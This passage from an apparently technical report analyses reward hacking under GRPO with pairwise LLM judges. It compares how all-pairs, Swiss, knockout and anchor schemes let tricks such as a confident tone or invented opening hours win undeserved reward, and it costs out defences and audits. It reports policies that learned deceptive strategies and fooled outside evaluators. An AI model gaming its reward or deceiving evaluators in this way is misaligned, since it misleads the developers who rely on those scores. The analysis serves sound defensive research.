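Once all eight answers use the trick, it earns no advantage, but training doesn't discourage it either. If the policy gives an answer without the trick, that answer loses every comparison and gets an advantage of −2.65, so training makes such answers less likely.

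The pointwise judge in this example would produce the same advantages, since GRPO uses only differences within the group, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives. But its average score would rise from 5 to 7, and a developer could investigate why. The average win rate is always one half, so it would not reveal the trick.

If a trick comes in degrees, as sounding confident does, a policy can keep exaggerating it after every answer uses it, because one answer can always sound more confident than the rest. A pass-or-fail checker stops rewarding such differences when all the answers get the same mark. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of answers with zero advantage for this reason rose from about 40% to 69% during training. A pairwise judge that must pick a winner still favors some answers over others, so the policy keeps training on whatever differences remain.

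A penalty for moving away from the starting model could in principle stop a policy from exploiting the judge. But when Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of this penalty with a pointwise judge that didn't reason, the policy exploited the judge at every strength.

Developers therefore need a measure of progress that is separate from the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, recommends accuracy on held-out questions. It warns that even reward curves that reflect real progress can lag behind changes in the model by 50 to 100 steps. When the real task has no checkable answers, a developer can add some questions that have them, although these wouldn't reveal a trick that works only on essays.

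Comparing the policy with a fixed opponent gives a curve that can rise or fall, but the curve is only as reliable as the evaluator. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, comparisons with GPT-4o exposed the first policy's decline but made the deceptive policy look excellent. People could see the problem by reading the answers. The pointwise-trained policy, for instance, used the same deceptive strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected.

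## Does choosing comparisons adaptively give a policy new ways to exploit its judge?

Policies already learn to exploit judges that compare every pair. Adaptive selection could make this worse, because each verdict has more influence and can change which answers are compared next. No published experiment seems to have tested this by training policies with the same judge under different pairing schemes and measuring how much each policy exploited the judge. Worked examples and related studies suggest that adaptive selection does add risk when an answer's opponent is predictable, as with a fixed anchor, but adds little when opponents are drawn at random.

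### The closest experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with five pairing schemes and one judge, but they measured win rates, and one of the two evaluators was the training judge. Their test of the seeded knockout on real data from Amap, a map service, is some evidence against serious hacking. Explicit criteria determine whether a search for places on Amap succeeded, and accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, which would be surprising if the policy had learned only to exploit its judge. They did not report accuracy on this data for the other schemes.

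Yang and colleagues evaluated their policy mainly with the same judge that trained it. With eight knockouts per prompt, the policy's score was still rising late in training, from 53.84 at step 1,100 to 55.34 at step 1,600. That rise could come from writing better reports or from exploiting the judge more effectively, and they checked the policy with a different judge only at step 600.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, used the same reward model to compare a policy's answers either with each other or with several anchor answers written by a fixed reference policy. With eight-billion-parameter models and a policy that reasoned before answering, the anchor version scored 39.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 38.7 for comparison within the group. On mathematics questions with known answers, it scored 47.8, against 46.4. The anchors caused no obvious loss of correctness, but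 the researchers did not check whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

*Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation using the same scoring model with and without a reference answer. Hacking appeared after about 3,000 samples without the reference and about 4,000 with it. The version with the reference also replaced a raw score with a probability, which may explain part of the delay.

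None of these experiments isolates the effect of adaptive pairing. The case for or against each route below therefore rests mostly on calculation.

### One undeserved win under four schemes

Suppose the judge compares the eight answers in the running example correctly, except that it prefers G, the second-worst, to B, the second-best. The table shows how this error changes G's advantage if the two meet in the first round of a tournament, or if B is the anchor. In the anchor scheme, an answer gets 1 for beating B and 0 for losing, and B's own reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a Swiss tournament, an answer's reward is the share of its matches that it wins, and in a knockout it is the number of matches won.

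| Scheme | Comparisons | G's advantage without the error | G's advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | −1.09 | −0.73 |
| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Single knockout | 7 | −0.83 | +0.12 |
| B as anchor | 7 | −0.58 | +1.48 |

When the judge compares all pairs, beating B raises G's win rate by one seventh, and training still discourages G. When B is the anchor, G's score depends only on that win. G then ties with A for the highest reward in the group, and the judge never makes the six other comparisons that would have exposed G.

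Swiss pairing is the exception. After its undeserved win, G meets only better answers, loses twice and finishes with one win, as it would have without the error. B also recovers and finishes with two wins. But the error can still change the other pairings, which is how C and D lost out to E and F in the earlier Swiss example.

In a seeded knockout, one seeding error can spread to other answers' ranks even if the judge makes no further mistakes. Suppose F's confident tone gets it the second seed when it should be sixth, and the judge then gets every match right. F beats G in the first round, then loses to B in the semifinal. It finishes third or fourth, with an advantage of at least +0.22 instead of the −0.65 it should get. D, now seeded fifth, loses to C in the first round and finishes in the bottom half.

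### Which tricks gain from this?

These examples assume that the wrong verdict falls on the comparison where it matters most. If the system picks the anchor at random from the other seven answers, B is the anchor only one time in seven, so G's expected gain in reward is one seventh, the same as when all pairs are compared. In that case, concentrating the reward on one comparison adds noise but no bias.

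A policy can exploit a predictable anchor. Suppose the anchor comes from greedy decoding and is always an itinerary without opening hours, while about half of the sampled itineraries include them, and the judge prefers itineraries that do. An answer with invented opening hours then beats the anchor every time. An all-pairs comparison would also compare it with answers that have real opening hours, and the invented ones would give it no advantage over those.

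The size of this effect depends on how the anchor changes. A greedy anchor changes with the policy, so once most answers list opening hours, the anchor will too. An outside model's answer stays the same, so with plain wins and losses, a trick no longer gives an advantage once all eight answers beat the anchor. All-pairs comparison puts no such limit on exaggerating a trick.

Tricks that work equally well on every opponent gain nothing from a scheme that uses fewer comparisons. Suppose all eight answers are equally good, but one has a confident tone that wins it 60% of its comparisons. Its average advantage is about 0.5 with all pairs, 0.35 with three Swiss rounds and 0.29 with a knockout. A real improvement that won 60% of its comparisons would get the same advantages, so using fewer comparisons reduces the reward for both.

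### Fewer contradictions to notice

Comparing all pairs can reveal a wrong verdict through the contradictions it causes. If the judge prefers G to B but gets every other pair right, four triples form cycles, because each of C, D, E and F loses to B and beats G. The wrong verdict is easy to pick out because it belongs to all four cycles, while every other verdict belongs to at most one.

In the earlier Swiss example, the same mistake produces one loop, in which G beats B, B beats C, C beats F and F beats G. Any of those four verdicts could be the wrong one. A single knockout cannot produce a loop, because each loser is eliminated and the seven matches form a tree. Comparing each answer once with an anchor cannot produce one either.

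Wang, Zhu and colleagues use contradictions between verdicts to repair rankings. Their method asks about each pair eight times, then looks for the order that agrees with the most verdicts, giving more weight to pairs on which the votes agree. With the eight-billion-parameter reward model, voting and repair together raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 38.7 to 40.0. The paper reports no result for repair alone. Eight votes on every pair in a group of eight take 224 calls, so a system that chose an adaptive scheme to save money is unlikely to use this method.

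However, contradictions reveal only inconsistent errors. If the judge always prefers F because of its tone, F finishes first in a ranking without cycles, and even a complete round-robin would not expose the problem.

### Cycles let the draw decide

When a judge's preferences form a cycle, the order of the comparisons can determine the winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat every other answer. If the judge compares all pairs, each of the three wins six of its seven comparisons and gets an advantage of +1.12.

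In a standard seeded bracket, the second and third seeds meet in the semifinal, and the winner meets the first seed in the final. Whichever of the three is seeded first always wins the tournament. If A is seeded first, B eliminates C, the only answer that could have beaten A. The top reward therefore depends entirely on the seeding round, where an answer only has to compare well with the anchor.

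Something similar happens when an anchor is the only opponent. Xu and colleagues found that their ranking of 20 chatbots changed when the baseline changed, for instance from Llama-3-70B to Claude 3 Opus. They found cycles on individual prompts but none in the chatbots' average results, at least when the judge compared each pair in both orders. A rollout group has only one prompt, so averaging across prompts can't remove its cycles.

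### Could a policy learn to use the bracket?

The policy can learn to exploit the pairing only if something about an answer's text predicts which answers it is compared with, how often, or in which position. Although the policy never sees the bracket, gradient descent reinforces any trait of its answers that correlates with higher reward. If the system draws the bracket at random, no trait can predict an answer's place in it, so the draw's effect on reward averages out.

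Some schemes let a policy influence how many comparisons its attempts get. The live-opponent method of Zhou and colleagues compares attempts as they finish, so short attempts tend to come first and are compared with up to seven others, while the longest is compared with only three. The penalty in the Bradley-Terry fit pulls strengths towards zero, especially when there are few comparisons. Against opponents of average strength, an attempt that wins every comparison gets a strength of about 1.9 after seven wins and 1.3 after three. An attempt that loses every comparison gets about −1.9 after seven losses and −1.3 after three. A policy could therefore raise the strength of a bad attempt by making it longer. This is a prediction from the formula, and the effect may be too small to matter in practice.

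If the judge favours the first position, always showing the current leader first also gives an answer that wins early an edge in every later match. Any trait that helps an answer win its first comparison therefore helps it gain that edge.

Even where such a link exists, the policy has to find it by chance often enough to learn to exploit it. In a control experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a policy began to exploit a deliberately flawed judge at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 faulty answers. A policy that the researchers had not fine-tuned to use tricks produced them in only five of 76,800 answers and never began to exploit the judge. A trick that works against only one kind of opponent earns rewards even less often, since any two answers in a random knockout among eight equally good ones meet in only a quarter of brackets.

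### Losing on purpose

Chess players have long discussed a way to game Swiss pairing called the Swiss Gambit, in which a player deliberately loses or draws an early match to meet weaker opponents later. Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner (2023) give an example with eight players and three rounds, in which the fourth-strongest player deliberately loses the first match and finishes one place and one point higher than if they had played honestly.

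They then simulated 1,000 tournaments, each with 32 players and five rounds, using the official chess pairing rules. In the version where players' ratings fully determined every result, a tournament had an average of 12 chances for a profitable gambit, or 54 if it lasted 11 rounds. Even in the longer tournaments, a gambit typically gained only about three places.

In the other version, the researchers drew results at random, with probabilities based on almost four million real games, and profitable gambits nearly disappeared. To look for them, the researchers simulated the rest of the tournament 200 times for each possible result and recommended a gambit only if it led to significantly better final places. Players who followed this advice gained nothing on average, and those who followed simpler rules, such as comparing average final places, ended up with worse places.

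The study is reassuring about Swiss pairing, but its results transfer poorly to training. In the simulations, the player decides whether to lose after seeing every other result of the round. In training, an answer is finished before the judge reads it and every comparison uses the same text, so a trait that loses the first match will usually lose later ones too.

Under Swiss pairing, however, an early loss has little effect on an answer's reward. With a perfect judge and rematches allowed, suppose that B or C loses a first-round match it should have won. B still finishes with two wins, while C's average falls from about 2.0 to 1.8. Such small penalties weaken the training signal, but the policy still has no reason to lose, since neither answer gains from it.

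### Guarantees against corrupted verdicts

Research on dueling bandits includes algorithms that tolerate some deliberately false verdicts. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an adversary see which two options the learner has chosen and what the true verdict is. The adversary may then flip the verdict, but at most $C$ times in $T$ comparisons. Their algorithm keeps regret, the total shortfall from always choosing the best option, to at most the order of

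$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe an option, and $\kappa$ is the smallest rate at which the win probability changes with the difference in quality. The algorithm achieves this by giving less weight to comparisons about which it is very uncertain, where one false verdict could do the most damage. A matching lower bound shows that the cost of corruption has to grow in proportion to $C$.

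A learner choosing from a fixed list of $n$ options can do well without describing them by features. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives an algorithm in which two ordinary bandit learners each choose one of the options to compare, and each tries to beat the other's choice. With this algorithm, corruption adds about $C$ to the regret. The best earlier method multiplied $C$ by $n^2/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the best option's smallest edge over a rival. For eight options and the 80% judge, that factor is about 213.

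A persistent bias violates the assumption behind these results. If an adversary flips 50 verdicts in total, the corruption per comparison falls from 0.05 after 1,000 comparisons to 0.0005 after 100,000. But if a confident tone flips 5% of all verdicts, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the corruption per comparison stays at 0.05. The bound then doesn't rule out the learner making poor choices forever. If the bias is present in every comparison, the algorithm can't distinguish it from quality, because the judge's preferences are its only data.

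The same limit applies to preference data collected in advance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to protect DPO against an attacker who flips up to $K$ of $N$ labels. The method removes the $K$ pairs whose labels, if flipped, could change the training gradient the most. It does not identify which labels are false. Removing correctly labeled pairs adds a gradient error of at most $4\beta K/N$, where $\beta$ is a DPO setting. If a bias affects 5% of the labels, this bound is $0.2\beta$ however large the dataset is.

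### Options that manipulate their own rewards

Bandit theory also covers options that can alter their own rewards to get chosen more often. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study this in ordinary bandits, with the total change across all options limited to a budget $B$. Three standard algorithms, including Thompson sampling, keep regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\max(B, n\ln T)$ for $n$ options, so average regret per round still goes to zero if $B$ grows more slowly than $T$. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) adds that, for one common algorithm, a poor option's budget must grow at least in proportion to the number of extra times it gets chosen.

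These results depend on manipulation using up a limited resource. A seller who inflates ratings may run out of money, but a policy can write every answer in a confident tone without using any up. Manipulation is then effectively unlimited, and the guarantee is not useful.

Two other strategies from this literature matter less under GRPO. *Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) describes earlier work in which agents keep part of each reward and can collude to leave the learner very little. Eight answers in a rollout group can't all gain, because their advantages add up to zero. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) considers agents who enter copies of the same option. A successful trick similarly spreads through a group, but each answer that uses it then earns a smaller advantage.

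### When adaptive selection helps

Adaptive selection can also make hacking harder, because it can direct more scrutiny to the answers that training is about to reinforce. Swiss pairing does this automatically, as when G's undeserved win led to two harder matches. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) writes reward programs for simulated agents and has a vision model compare the resulting behaviour in pairs. It uses Swiss pairing partly to prevent one misjudgement from deciding the winner. It also keeps a written record of contradictory or uncertain evidence, which a count of successes would omit.

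The saved calls can also go to a second judge. Three Swiss rounds leave 16 of the 28 calls needed to compare all pairs. With 12 of those, a different judge could compare the top four answers with each other in both orders, bringing the total to 24 calls. Both judges would then have compared every answer in the top half. This check would miss good answers that the first judge wrongly put in the bottom half, but an answer that exploits the first judge has to reach the top half before training reinforces it. Rechecking the top four with the first judge instead would catch only its random errors.

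### What defences cost

The table lists defences for a group of eight answers and the number of judge calls each one adds. Without the defence, a single anchor takes seven calls and three Swiss rounds take 12.

| Defence | Added calls per group | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw and random answer order | 0 | Traits that predict an answer's opponents or position |
| New random anchor for each group | 0 | Traits that beat one particular anchor |
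| Both answer orders in all Swiss rounds | 12 | Position bias |
| Second judge for the top two, both orders | 2 | Tricks that fool only the first judge and reach first place |
| Second judge for the top four, both orders | 12 | Tricks that fool only the first judge and reach the top half |
| All-pairs audit of one group in 100, same judge | 0.28 | Rewards that come from the pairing scheme |
| All-pairs audit of one group in 100, another evaluator, both orders | 0.56 | Tricks that fool only the training judge |

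Randomizing the draw and the answer order should be the default, since it requires no extra judge calls. Changing the anchor doesn't either. *Writing-Zero* picks a random answer from each group as the reference for the others, so the policy can't adapt to a fixed opponent. But some random anchors separate few answers or none. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 fixed anchors, and even with the most informative one, two models received different verdicts only 61% of the time. With the strongest model as the anchor, the figure was only 45%.

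Using several anchors at once reduces each one's influence on the reward but requires more judge calls. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors were enough for most of the benefit, and that 256 were no better or slightly worse. With eight anchors, a trick that beats only one of them gains an eighth of the maximum reward, about the same as when all pairs of answers are compared. But comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 calls, while comparing all pairs takes 28, because each verdict within the group counts towards two answers' rewards.

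Combining defences can cancel all the savings from adaptive selection. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark for recovering research ideas, runs a Swiss tournament among hypotheses from four models. Models may not judge matches involving their own hypotheses, so the other two models judge each match, each in both orders. Each match therefore takes four calls, and the six matches take 24. Under the same rules, eight answers and three Swiss rounds would take 48 calls, while judging each of the 28 pairs once would take 28.

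A second judge may also have the same weakness as the first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to solve school mathematics problems with itself as the judge. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. Qwen3-4B, a judge from another model family, accepted 35% of Gemma's wrong answers before this training, and 62% and 64% after two of these runs. The rate did not rise in a run without hacking. These judges assessed one answer at a time, but the policy that Liu and colleagues trained on comparisons also fooled evaluators that were not used in its training.

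The researchers noticed the problem because they had the correct answers. For tasks without known correct answers, people need to read some of the audited groups, since a second model's approval is weak evidence. Auditing one group in 100 adds about 5% to the number of calls. In a run of 1,000 steps with 16 prompts each, three Swiss rounds take 192,000 calls, and having another evaluator compare all pairs in both orders for the audited groups adds 8,960.

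The audit with the training judge requires half as much judging and isolates the effect of the pairing scheme. A developer can take a trait such as length or a confident tone, and compare the average advantage of answers that have it under the pairing scheme and under all pairs. If the average is higher under the pairing scheme, the choice of pairs is rewarding the trait. If it is as high or higher under all pairs, the problem lies with the judge, and comparing more pairs won't fix it.
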